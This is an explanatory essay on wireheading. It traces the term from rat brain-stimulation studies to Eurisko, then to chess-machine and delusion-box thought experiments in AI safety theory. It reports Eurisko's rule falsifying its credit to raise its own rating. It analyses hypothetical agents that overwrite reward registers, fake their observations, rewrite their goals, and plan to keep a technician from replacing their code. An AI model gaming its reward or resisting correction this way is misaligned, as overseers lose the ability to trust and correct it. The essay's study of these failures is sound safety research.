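# When reasoning about the true objective fails to prevent wireheading

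## The argument that a reasoning agent will not wirehead

An animal, person or machine wireheads when it takes control of the signal that measures its success instead of succeeding. In artificial intelligence, the worry is that a system that pursues a goal and can change its own score may raise the score and leave the task undone. A well-known argument, which took shape in the 2000s, holds that a capable agent will refuse to do this because it can foresee that tampering would not advance its real goal. The argument rests on premises that its defenders did not always state.

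### From rats to machines

The term "wireheading" goes back to a chance result with rats. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was studying how electric stimulation of the midbrain affects behaviour. According to Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, one electrode missed its target, and the rat with that electrode kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current. Olds found that he could steer the rat almost anywhere by rewarding each step with a small shock. He then kept it from food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm, and it learned to go there and stop without ever going on to the food.

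Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, published the finding, and Olds went on to measure it with a pedal that let the rat switch on the current itself. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that with no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding current, it pressed 200 times an hour or more, and as many as 7,000 times an hour when the electrode was in the most effective region. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to get the current, and endured more foot pain for it than rats that had gone a day without food would endure for a meal.

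In 1958, Olds described varied behaviour among rats that could press a pedal to stimulate their own brains. One rat pressed over 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down a good deal when they had the pedal all day. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, repeats a common but less varied version of the story, in which the rats pressed on until they died early. Olds thought that the current excited cells that normally pass on the effects of food and sex, so the rats could get the signal without either.

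In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study for safe AI, Yudkowsky (2001) traces the term "wireheading" to Larry Niven's science fiction story "Death by Ecstasy", in which people run a current into their own pleasure centres. Yudkowsky applies the term to machines, using "wirehead AI" for an AI that has replaced its goal with the indicator of success.

Yudkowsky had in mind Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built to invent its own rules of thumb and rate their worth. Eurisko once produced a rule with a rating close to the maximum of 999. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. He fixed this by moving some of the code into a layer that the rest of the program could not modify. Yudkowsky expected such protection to work for early systems but fail in the long term, so he looked for a reason why a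 capable system would leave its own scoring alone.

### The measurement chain

Suppose a household robot has the job of keeping a floor clean. A camera photographs the floor, a program counts the dirty tiles, and the result goes into memory as a number between 0 (filthy) and 1 (spotless). What happens in the world reaches the robot's memory by a causal path, the measurement chain:

outcome in the world → sensor or judge → stored number

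The stored number is the robot's reward signal when the robot receives it as feedback. The intended objective is what the designer wanted, here a clean floor, whether or not anyone wrote it down correctly. The count of dirty tiles in the photograph is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the objective. As long as nothing disturbs the chain, the proxy and the objective change together, and an observer who saw only the number could not tell which the robot was pursuing.

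A robot can wirehead at any link in the chain that produces its reward. It could hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera, alter the counting program, or write a 1 directly into memory. Researchers call this reward tampering, which means interfering with the reward function (the rule that produces the reward), its inputs, or the feedback that shapes it. They use the older word "wireheading" in different ways. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) reserve it for an agent that corrupts the evidence or reward reaching it from outside, and treat an agent rewriting its own goal as a separate problem, while Yampolskiy counts both as wireheading.

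Reward hacking is a broader term for scoring well on a flawed objective without achieving what the designer intended, with or without tampering. If the robot pushes the dirt under the sofa, the camera works, the program counts correctly, and the number accurately reflects what the camera can see. The fault lies in the choice of proxy. Yampolskiy's survey makes a similar distinction in its discussion of machines that carry out orders too literally. A machine ordered to make all people happy might surgically fix permanent smiles on their faces without tampering with any sensors.

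### Choosing by expected utility

The argument against wireheading concerns agents that choose by looking ahead. Such an agent has a world model, an internal account of how the world works and what its actions would cause. It also has a utility function, which gives each possible future a score. The standard rule for combining them appears in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016):

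V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) × u(s)

Here *a* is an action and *s* is a possible state of the world. B(s | a) is the probability, according to the world model, that the world ends up in state *s* if the agent does *a*, and u(s) is the utility of that state. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every state by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total.

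Suppose a clean floor has utility 1 and a dirty floor has utility 0. The robot's model predicts a 90 per cent chance of a clean floor if it cleans, and a 5 per cent chance if it uses the trick with the photograph, since somebody else might mop the floor. Cleaning has an expected utility of 0.9 and the trick 0.05, so the robot cleans. Its model also predicts that the trick would put a 1 in its memory, but this doesn't affect the choice because the reward signal isn't in the formula.

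### The premises

Behind this small calculation stand five premises.

1. The goal is about the world. The utility function scores states of the world, as opposed to sensor readings or the contents of memory.
2. The world model is accurate where it matters. It represents the goal correctly and predicts correctly what tampering would do.
3. The written goal is the intended one. The utility function ranks futures as the designer would.
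4. The agent scores its plans with the utility function it has now, and disregards the one it would have afterwards.
5. The agent does choose in this way. Its behaviour comes from scoring predicted futures and from no other process.

If the robot's utility function scored the stored number, contrary to premise 1, the trick would earn a certain 1, while cleaning would earn about 0.9. The robot would then use the photograph, and greater intelligence would only make it better at doing so. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes two kinds of system on this basis. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn from reward and whose only goal is to maximise it, may hijack their own reward function. The essay is about a future design whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs".

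Premise 2 fails if the robot has learned to equate the floor with whatever the camera shows. Its goal is still a clean floor, but its model predicts that the photograph will produce one. The formula then returns the wrong answer even though the arithmetic is correct.

A failure of premise 3 can look exactly like wireheading from outside. Suppose the designer gives the robot the objective "no dirt in view of the camera". This objective is about the world, and the robot may model it without error, but covering the lens satisfies it completely, so the robot has done the job by its own standard. The other four premises together explain why an agent would not cheat on the goal it has, but premise 3 is needed to conclude that the designer gets a clean floor.

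Premise 4 matters once the robot can edit its own utility function. It could install one that assigns every state a value of 1. The future after the edit would score perfectly under the new function but lower under the present one, because the edited robot would have no reason to clean and the floor would stay dirty. If the robot never compares futures, premise 5 fails and the formula does not describe how it acts. For example, if training simply strengthened whatever came before a high reward, a robot that once blocked the camera by accident may go on blocking it.

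### How its defenders put the argument

Yudkowsky's 2001 version of the argument starts from the difference between a goal and the stored representation of a goal. A system might estimate that one of its subgoals has a 90 per cent chance of leading to the larger goal it serves. If the system changed the stored figure to 100 per cent, it would spend more effort on that subgoal, so the change looks useful when judged by that subgoal alone. But a single higher-level process makes the decisions, and it rates every action, including changes to the system itself, by predicted success at the final goals. Once it can predict far enough ahead to account for the harm to the other goals, it will rate the change as undesirable. Yudkowsky added that a system too limited to make such predictions should leave its goal system alone, in effect conceding that the argument does not yet protect such a system.

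Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in a 2008 talk that almost any sufficiently powerful system will want to preserve its utility function. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he says that whether a system is vulnerable to wireheading depends on exactly how the designer formulates that function, and he gives a chess machine as an example. He also lists three odd cases in which an agent gains by changing its utility function: the function may refer to its own stored value, it may take up memory the agent could use better, or the agent may want to deter an enemy by giving itself a visible desire for revenge. In all three, the change rates well under the agent's current function. Premise 4 therefore allows an agent to change its goals if the change serves the goals it started with.

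Daniel Dewey stated the argument most explicitly in 2011, in a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces. Dewey argued that a utility maximiser ranks all its actions, including taking control of its own utility function, by the utility function it has when it chooses. A plan to install a different function is unlikely to rank high, so the agent will not choose it. Dewey applied the same reasoning to an agent that might fool its future self by editing its memories.

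The argument is harder to extend to sensors, because Dewey's agent computes utility from its history of actions and observations and has no direct access to the world. He answered that tampering leaves traces in that history, and that a "properly designed" utility function would detect them and stop relying on the affected readings. This is weaker than his argument about self-rewriting, which rests on how the agent chooses and holds whatever its utility function contains. The sensor argument requires somebody to have written a utility function that can recognise every kind of tampering within the agent's reach.

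Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function. Requiring proof is stricter than requiring a favourable estimate, and it creates a problem. By Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only if it can already prove the statement. An agent therefore cannot approve a rewritten version of itself merely because the new version will also act only on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that this obstacle held back work on agents that must prove their actions good. The paper sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility instead, which do not face the obstacle.

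The best-known illustration is Yudkowsky's, also from 2011. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He does not want to kill people now, so if he correctly predicts what the pill does, he refuses it because taking it would make killings more likely. Yudkowsky drew from this a "folk theorem" that, under ordinary circumstances, rational agents modify themselves only in ways that preserve their utility function. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, extends the reasoning to a machine that wants only paperclips. Such a machine turns down any change that would stop it wanting them, since its changed self would make fewer. The argument applies whether or not the goal is a good one. It does depend on the agent correctly predicting what a change will do, and the same entry allows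 that less advanced agents might not understand which self-modifications lead to which outcomes.

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into theorems about three kinds of agent, each able to change itself in any way at any time. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Its optimal choice is to install a function that always returns 1, which earns the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for each later step. If γ is 0.9, the total is 10. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its future choices will follow its present policy whatever it does to itself. It therefore can't distinguish harmless changes from ruinous ones and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that the modified agent will make the future choices.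 Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy such an agent actually adopts continues to choose optimally by the original utility function.

The theorem supports premise 4 and shows that foresight is needed as well, but it assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification would do. It also covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to the inputs. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might still alter the program that sends its reward, which is the kind of tampering that premise 1 has to exclude. On premise 3, they call safety against self-modification "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad". A realistic agent with a badly written goal will even resist the designer's attempts to correct it.

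### A near consensus and a dissent

Yampolskiy's survey of the field reports a consensus that advanced future machines able to predict the consequences of self-modification will avoid wireheading, and cites Dewey, Omohundro, Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and the writer Tim Tyler for it. He wrote that the reinforcement learners of his own day do wirehead, because they pursue only the reward signal. He did not accept the consensus about future machines, mainly because no real agent can predict the effects of changing itself without error, and he considered the problem unsolved.

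*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) presents a more recent challenge to premise 4. It argues that when an agent is unsure whether its present utility function captures what it values, maximising that function directly is strictly worse than first refining the values behind it. This gives the agent no reason to tamper with its score, because the refinement is meant to serve values it already has. But it weakens the case for treating the present utility function as final, and an agent that treats its goal as provisional needs some way to tell an improvement from a corruption.

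The defenders mostly argued about an idealised agent, defined so that all five premises hold. The nine cases that follow range from a chess machine with a win counter to language models that grade themselves, and each tests at least one of the premises.

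## A chess machine that counts its own wins

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, describes a chess-playing machine whose utility function is the number of games it will win in the future. The machine has a model of the world, a model of itself acting in that world, and a counter in memory that records its wins. It could wirehead by increasing the counter without playing.

Omohundro argues that the machine will consider a version of itself that raises the counter and predict that this version wins no extra games. The altered machine would win fewer, because it would spend its time on the counter. Omohundro expects the machine to reject the change and to work hard to prevent it.

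In a talk the same year, Omohundro also described the opposite case. A chess robot keeps its number of wins in a register, a small store in memory. If its utility function is "make this register as big as possible", the robot can skip the chess and increase the number directly. The two machines may have the same skill and foresight, but this one scores the record of games rather than the games themselves.

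### The two plans in numbers

Omohundro gives no figures, but a small example shows how the machine would choose. The machine has 100 time steps. Each game takes ten steps, and the machine has an 80 per cent chance of winning it. The register starts at 0 and stops at its maximum of 65,535. Overwriting it takes one step.

If the machine only plays, it completes ten games and wins eight on average. If it first spends a step writing 65,535 into the register, it has 99 steps for play. It completes nine games, wins 7.2 on average, and has nine steps left over.

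| Plan | Utility = games won | Utility = final number in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Play ten games | 8 | 8 |
| Overwrite the register, then play nine games | 7.2 | 65,535 |
| Overwrite the register, then stop | 0 | 65,535 |

A chess machine will play chess if it scores actual wins, but it will overwrite its win register if it scores the count stored there. Once that count is at its maximum, playing on and stopping score the same. Better foresight would not help, because the machine already predicts the outcome correctly.

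The wins machine refuses by a margin of only 0.8 games, and only because tampering takes time from play. With 101 steps, it could overwrite the register in the spare step and still play ten games, so both plans would score 8. A utility function over wins gives the machine no reason to tamper, but when tampering takes no time from play, the machine has a reason to leave the register alone only if it has some use for a correct count. If it consults the register to find out which openings work, a false number will make it lose games later, so it has a motive to defend the register. This fits Omohundro's wider claim that almost all such systems will protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption".

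### Why ordinary testing cannot tell the machines apart

Let W be the number of games won in some history and R the final number in the register. The register starts at 0, and the program adds 1 to it after each win. If nothing else writes to the register, each game either adds 1 to both W and R or changes neither. So R = W in every history without tampering, up to the 65,535 wins the register can hold.

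The two utility functions therefore give every such history the same score. They also give the same expected score to every strategy that never tampers, so they rank those strategies in the same order. Both machines prefer the same openings and accept the same sacrifices. A tester who watched 50,000 games would learn a lot about how well the machine plays, but wouldn't be able to tell which function it has.

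The difference appears only when the machine can write to the register and knows that it can. A tester could give it that opportunity, but this would cover only the kinds of tampering the tester had thought of. Alternatively, the tester could read the utility function, if somebody wrote it in code.

### The condition about correct representation

Even with a readable function that counts "games won," Omohundro's conclusion holds only if "games of chess" and "winning" are "correctly represented" in the machine's internal model. The machine compares predicted futures and uses that model to determine which of them contain wins.

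Suppose the machine learned what a win is from records of past games, in which the register rose by one with every win. Those records fit both "a win is a checkmate or a resignation by the opponent" and "a win is a rise in the register". A machine that learned the second definition predicts 65,535 wins from overwriting the register, so it overwrites it, even though its objective is still to win and its arithmetic is correct.

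The machine need not be convinced of the wrong idea for this to happen. Let p be the probability it gives to the idea that a win is a rise in the register. Playing has an expected utility of 8 on either idea. Overwriting and then playing nine games has an expected utility of

(1 − p) × 7.2 + p × 65,535

This exceeds 8 once p is greater than about 1 in 82,000. So even a machine that is 99.99 per cent sure of the right idea will tamper, because tampering would yield so much more utility if the wrong idea were true. Limiting utility helps a good deal. If the function counts no more than ten wins, p has to exceed about 29 per cent before the machine will tamper. The condition about representation is therefore hard to meet when utility has a high ceiling, and a designer who can't guarantee a perfect model may do better to lower the ceiling.

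### Changing the goal instead of the count

The machine might also rewrite its utility function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with their own chess example, in which an agent types moves such as "Knight F3" into a text interface and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

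Whether the agent uses the command depends on whether it is hedonistic, ignorant or realistic. The three kinds differ in which utility function scores the future, and in which policy (the rule for selecting actions) the agent expects to follow in it. Write *u* and *π* for the present function and policy, and *u′* and *π′* for those the agent will have after its next action. E is the average over what may happen, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of everything later, worked out in the same way. The value of an action is then:

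- hedonistic: E[*u′* + γV(*π*)]
- ignorant: E[*u* + γV(*π*)]
- realistic: E[*u* + γV(*π′*)]

The ten-game machine illustrates the effect of these differences. In the model Everitt and colleagues use, an agent can change its function in the same step as an ordinary move, so the change takes no extra time. The example assumes that each win scores 1, that there is no discounting, and that the changed machine moves at random and wins no games because it gains nothing by winning.

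| Way of valuing the future | Keep the function | Install "always 1" | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Changes its function |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Keeps its function |

The hedonistic machine gives itself a point for every game, won or lost. Everitt and colleagues associate this kind of valuation with reinforcement learning. After the change, the machine may care only about stopping anybody from restoring the old function. At worst, it cares only about surviving and could be hard to shut down. In milder cases, it doesn't care whether somebody shuts it down.

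The ignorant machine expects to keep playing as well as before, so it rates its two choices equally. An agent tends to be ignorant in this sense if its designer treats it as separate from the world it acts on. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, because the accident changes how the rover will act.

Only the realistic machine has a reason to refuse, because it applies the present-utility premise and also predicts that its changed self will play badly. Researchers who study reward tampering call a closely related design current-reward-function optimisation. Omohundro later used the same reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) to argue that a system that aims to play good chess should resist a change of goal if the change means less chess.

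The tie in the ignorant row explains why Everitt and colleagues' result improves on an earlier one. Bill Hibbard had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not modify itself if it does so only for a strict increase in value. Such an agent leaves itself unchanged whenever the values tie, so the result also covers ignorant agents, which are safe only because of this tie-breaking rule. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents holds however the agent breaks ties. It covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches, so a modified agent might still act badly in situations that its policy would never lead to.

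Another weakness of the text-interface agent is that its original utility function is the reward it last received, which makes it a register machine. Realistic valuation makes the agent keep that goal but does not turn it into a goal about chess, so the agent may still cheat to satisfy it. If it could alter the chess program to report a win after every move, it would judge the change by its current utility function and approve.

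Realistic valuation can also damage the world model. An agent must sometimes try unfamiliar actions, or it may never discover that its model is wrong. But exploring usually lowers expected utility by the agent's current estimate, so, as Everitt and colleagues note, a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. A chess machine with a mistaken idea of winning could therefore remove its own means of finding the mistake.

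Yampolskiy imagines an agent that judges the effects of changing itself with 99 per cent accuracy, which he calls superhuman. He argues that it would still get one such decision in a hundred wrong, so a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second would go astray as soon as it was turned on. This argument seems too quick, because most of those decisions would not concern self-modification, and a machine that knew its error rate could allow for it. Suppose a change would raise expected wins from 8 to 8.05 if it worked, but had a 1 per cent chance of ruining the machine's play altogether. Its expected value would be 0.99 × 8.05, or about 7.97, so the machine would decline it. The objection is stronger for errors that the machine doesn't know it makes, because it can't include them in the calculation.

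### Whether the real goal is fulfilment

Yampolskiy also raises a possibility that does not depend on mistakes. He suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design would realise that its function could have directed it to anything, and that its overall goal is to fulfil goals in general. It might then choose an easier goal and fulfil that instead. On this view, the chess machine would be more likely to wirehead if it understood itself better.

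A defender can reply that the utility function counts only wins and has no term for fulfilment. The statement "This machine does whatever its utility function rates highest" would be equally true of a machine that collected stamps, because it describes how the machine chooses, not what it counts. Learning that it is a maximiser could affect the machine's choice only by changing the probability or utility of some outcome. It changes neither the machine's 80 per cent chance of winning a game nor the value of a win, so the plan to adopt an easier goal still scores 0 against 8.

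The reply fails for a machine whose function does mention fulfilment. The hedonistic machine values its future by "the satisfaction of whatever function is in memory at the time", so it would score higher by adopting an easy goal. Omohundro thought that self-referential functions were obscure and unlikely to appeal to designers. But a designer might build a hedonistic agent by accident, by letting each step's reward come from whatever function is in force at that step. Yampolskiy's objection is therefore correct about hedonistic agents, but it does not show that a machine that values wins would become one by studying itself.

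He argues that some people wirehead because people have no explicit reward function and their goals are arbitrary, so without a real goal, wireheading is as valid as any other activity. He calls someone who would not give up their goal for anything "essentially wirehead proof". His evidence is mostly anecdotal (he mentions Gandhi and Mother Teresa), but if he is right about committed people, a machine with a fixed utility function over wins should be safe for the same reason. The objection still applies to systems whose goal nobody has fixed, or whose standards of success can be revised.

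### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko was a system of that kind. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program stored each concept as a unit with labelled slots. The Worth slot held a rating from 0 to 1,000, and the MyCreator slot named the person or rule that had produced the unit. Rules of thumb were units too, so the program could rate them, modify them and apply them to one another.

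The ratings often worked as Lenat intended. He set Eurisko to design fleets for Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, and it tested the designs in simulated battles. The Worth of energy guns began at 500 and fell to 100 after many battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to resist them. Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the game's rules had changed. Lenat checked the runs every 12 hours or so, removing Eurisko's bad rules and rewarding its good ones, and gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

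Some of the program's success came from loopholes. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, and the ship could fight on. Lenat remarked that such findings had little to do with real naval design. His aim was to win the tournament, though, and the loopholes helped the program do that without altering the count of wins.

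Eurisko did interfere with its own ratings of rules. One of the first rules it produced, H59, credited itself with other rules' discoveries. Eurisko gave high ratings to rules that were recorded as having made useful discoveries, and H59 falsified that record. Its high rating excited Lenat, who could not at first understand what was so good about it. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the journalist Johnson (1984) wrote that the rule had in effect "learned how to cheat".

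Eurisko generated rules by altering and combining existing ones, and favoured those with high ratings. A rule that happened to raise its own rating would do well, whether or not anything in the system foresaw the result. H59 had no model of the world and did not compare futures, so the word "learned" could suggest more planning than there was. Omohundro's argument concerns machines that choose by predicting consequences. No such choice produced H59, so it is not a counterexample to the argument.

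In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Lenat recalls leaving Eurisko to run overnight and often finding it "dead" the next morning. It had modified its own rules of judgement to rate making no errors as highly as making productive new discoveries. A program that does nothing makes no errors, so Eurisko met its new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

Eurisko is probably closer to the ignorant machine, although from outside it resembles the hedonistic machine, which exchanges a hard goal for one it can always satisfy. Lenat reports that whenever Eurisko modified its own control code, it introduced a bug, and he blames its inadequate grasp of programming and of how learning works. A realistic agent would have estimated how many discoveries it would make under the new standard and rejected the change on that basis.

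H59 was hard to stop because the program's rules had full access to its code and could have reached any safeguard Lenat added, so he moved some of the code into a protected layer. Another dangerous rule was to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible. It needed no such remedy because Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first rules to delete.

The protected layer blocked a rule that had arisen by trial and error and could not plan a way around it. Omohundro doubted that such barriers would stop an intelligent system that could gain by crossing them, since it would treat them as problems to solve. He suggested that a system built to feel revulsion at changing its own code might build other agents to run the changed code for it. In the numerical example, the wins machine would seldom have reason to try anything like this, but the register machine could gain more than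 65,000 points by getting past the barrier.

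## The delusion box: agents whose goal is about what they observe

The chess machine with a register benefited from overwriting a number in its own memory. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider tampering earlier in the measurement chain, where an agent alters the observations that reach it from its surroundings. They describe four agents with different goals, give each a device that can rewrite its observations, and ask which would use it. They argue that three would, including one that has an explicit goal and predicts the consequences correctly.

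All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it to model how an agent would act with unlimited computing power.

### How the box works

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and its history is the full record of both. Because its utility function scores histories rather than states of the world, the agent's beliefs about the world matter only for predicting what it will observe.

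Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. Events happen in the inner environment, and everything the agent observes passes through the delusion box on its way out:

o = d(oᵉ)

Here oᵉ is what the inner environment sends, d is the program running in the box, and o is what the agent receives. The agent supplies the program, so each action consists of d for the box and a move aᵉ in the inner environment. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

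A cleaning robot with such a box could send the move "mop the next tile" together with the program "whatever the camera sends, show a clean floor". For simplicity, Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment has no access to the program. The agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts and has to discover this by exploring. The argument concerns what the agent does once it is confident enough that the box exists.

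| Agent | What earns utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Replaces the reward with 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet the goal, worth half as much for each step of delay | Outputs the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Outputs something easy to predict |
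| Knowledge-seeking | A history that was as improbable as possible beforehand | Does not use it consistently |

All four utility functions are observation-based, meaning that the agent computes them from what it perceives. So premise 1, that the goal is about the world, is false for all four agents.

### When the reward-seeking agent uses the box

Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward per step it expects if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the value of using the box with a high estimate of the value of leaving it alone.

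If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward of trying is therefore at least p, the probability that the box exists.

An agent that leaves the box alone gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so leaving the box alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p).

The agent is certain to use the box once the low estimate exceeds the high one:

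p > pr + 1 − p

p(2 − r) > 1

p > 1/(2 − r)

For an agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. For an agent that expects 0.9, it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that expects a high honest reward has less to gain from the box, so it may need to be surer that the box exists before it gives up honest work.

A higher honest reward r only postpones the switch, because enough evidence will always take the agent past the threshold for switching as long as r is below the maximum. The agent needs odds of more than 2 to 1 in favour of the box when r is 0.5, 10 to 1 when r is 0.9, and 100 to 1 when r is 0.99. If it starts at even odds and each successful test of the box doubles them, it will pass these thresholds after two, four and seven tests.

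The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, and many agents would switch earlier. It assumes that a failed attempt earns no reward and that honest work earns the maximum if there is no box. If an attempt lost the agent no reward and honest work earned the same with or without a box, the agent would switch at any probability above zero.

Building the agent as a Gödel machine would not help either. Ring and Orseau note that such a machine could still use the box, because doing so scores well under its present utility function and the proof requirement therefore would not block it.

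*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) includes a version of this choice that runs in a web browser. The agent is a greatly simplified version of AIXI that considers a limited set of possible environments and plans six steps ahead. It searches a maze for a dispenser that gives reward. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the program can safely handle.

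The agent explores normally until the tile is within six steps, then stops exploring and heads straight for it. From then on, it receives the maximum reward for every action and does nothing useful. The agent heads for the tile before ever stepping on it, so it must already predict what the tile does. The demonstration therefore shows how such an agent chooses, but not whether it could discover a way to tamper by itself. It also shows that a short planning horizon can delay tampering, since this agent would have gone to the tile sooner with a longer one.

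### An explicit goal that the box can satisfy

Like the reward-seeking agent, the goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box, even though it has a goal besides reward. Its designer writes this goal into the utility function, and the agent plans how to reach it as soon as possible, with no outside reward involved.

Suppose the goal is a clean floor, and the designer writes it as "the camera shows a clean floor". Mopping takes ten steps, while the box can produce the right picture in one. Utility halves with each step, so success by mopping is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and success through the box is worth 2⁻¹. The agent uses the box once

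p × 2⁻¹ > 2⁻¹⁰

or when p exceeds 1 in 512, about 0.2 per cent. If mopping took only two steps, p would have to exceed 50 per cent. The figure for the longer job is so low partly because Ring and Orseau's agent discounts delay so steeply, but with any preference for speed, a harder task makes the box more attractive.

The agent makes no mistake here. It knows that the floor is dirty and that its own program produces the picture. As premise 4 requires, it judges the plan by its current utility function, which scores the plan highly because the goal refers only to pictures. Ring and Orseau remark that from its own point of view such an agent is just doing its job.

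The prediction-seeking agent goes wrong in a similar way. It may start by studying the world to predict it, but it can learn that it has a box well before it learns how everything else works. In Ring and Orseau's model, an agent makes roughly log₂(1/w) errors before it settles on a hypothesis to which it first gave probability w. Suppose it first gave a total probability of 1 in 1,000 to environments with a box, and 1 in a trillion to the exact environment it is in. It would then make about 10 errors before concluding that there is a box, and about 40 before identifying its environment. After the first 10 or so errors, it can have the box output only zeros and predict every one.

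The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. The reward-seeking agent only has to replace its reward, so it can still observe the world through the rest of its input. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, but point out that the agent, unlike a person, can still reason and take in information.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent is different

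The knowledge-seeking agent gains when its observations rule out many of the environments it had thought possible. Observations from the inner environment can keep doing this, but the box's output cannot, because the agent wrote the program and knows what it will produce. Once the agent has established that there is a box, using it constantly would only cut the agent off from the part of the world it has yet to learn about. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau gave the intuition that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment, but cannot fake knowledge that way.

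This depends on what the box can produce. Ring and Orseau's agent measures knowledge by how improbable its observations were, and random noise is improbable too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) therefore adds the condition that programs in the box cannot produce random observations. Aslanides found the same problem in AIXIjs, where two agents that sought unpredictable observations became fixated on a source of noise and stopped exploring. A third, which valued the change in its beliefs, explored normally because noise teaches an agent nothing about its environment. So a box with a random number generator might well capture Ring and Orseau's agent, but probably not one that measures what it has learned.

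Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. That seems too strong, even if the noise problem can be solved. A designer who wants a clean floor has little use for a robot that only studies it. *Model-based Utility Functions* objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need a way to avoid self-delusion that works for many goals.

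The claims about all four agents are also less secure than the notation suggests. Ring and Orseau present most of them as "statements" with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since worked out rigorously how an agent like AIXI can maximise a wide class of utility functions over histories. This makes the general framework more rigorous, but the delusion box is still a problem because a goal such as "the camera shows a clean floor" is itself a function of the history.

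### From reward to survival

So far the agents risked nothing by using the box, because nothing could damage them. AIXI's standard definition also assumes that nothing can damage the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption by storing the agent's code in the inner environment, where events can change it. An infinitely fast computer outside runs whatever code is stored there. The agent's action now has a third part, a proposed next version of its own code.

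They then define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They compare it with the reward-seeking agent in a simple case where the code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always makes the same move and sets the box's output to 0. The agent can also see its true reward elsewhere in its observations, so it loses no information by overwriting the reward signal.

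As long as its code is intact, the reward-seeking agent sets the box to give a reward of 1. If something changes the code, the simpleton takes over and the reward is 0. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 when the code is the original and 0 otherwise. Both agents look equally far ahead, so if they know their environment, the same behaviour is best for both.

Suppose a cleaning robot has set its reward to 1 per step and expects to run for 100 steps, but it foresees that a technician will replace its code after step 40. It will collect 40 points if it does nothing and 100 if it keeps the technician out. Mopping adds no points in either case. An agent that has seized its own reward may therefore still notice threats to its code and plan and act against them, even though it no longer has a reason to do its task.

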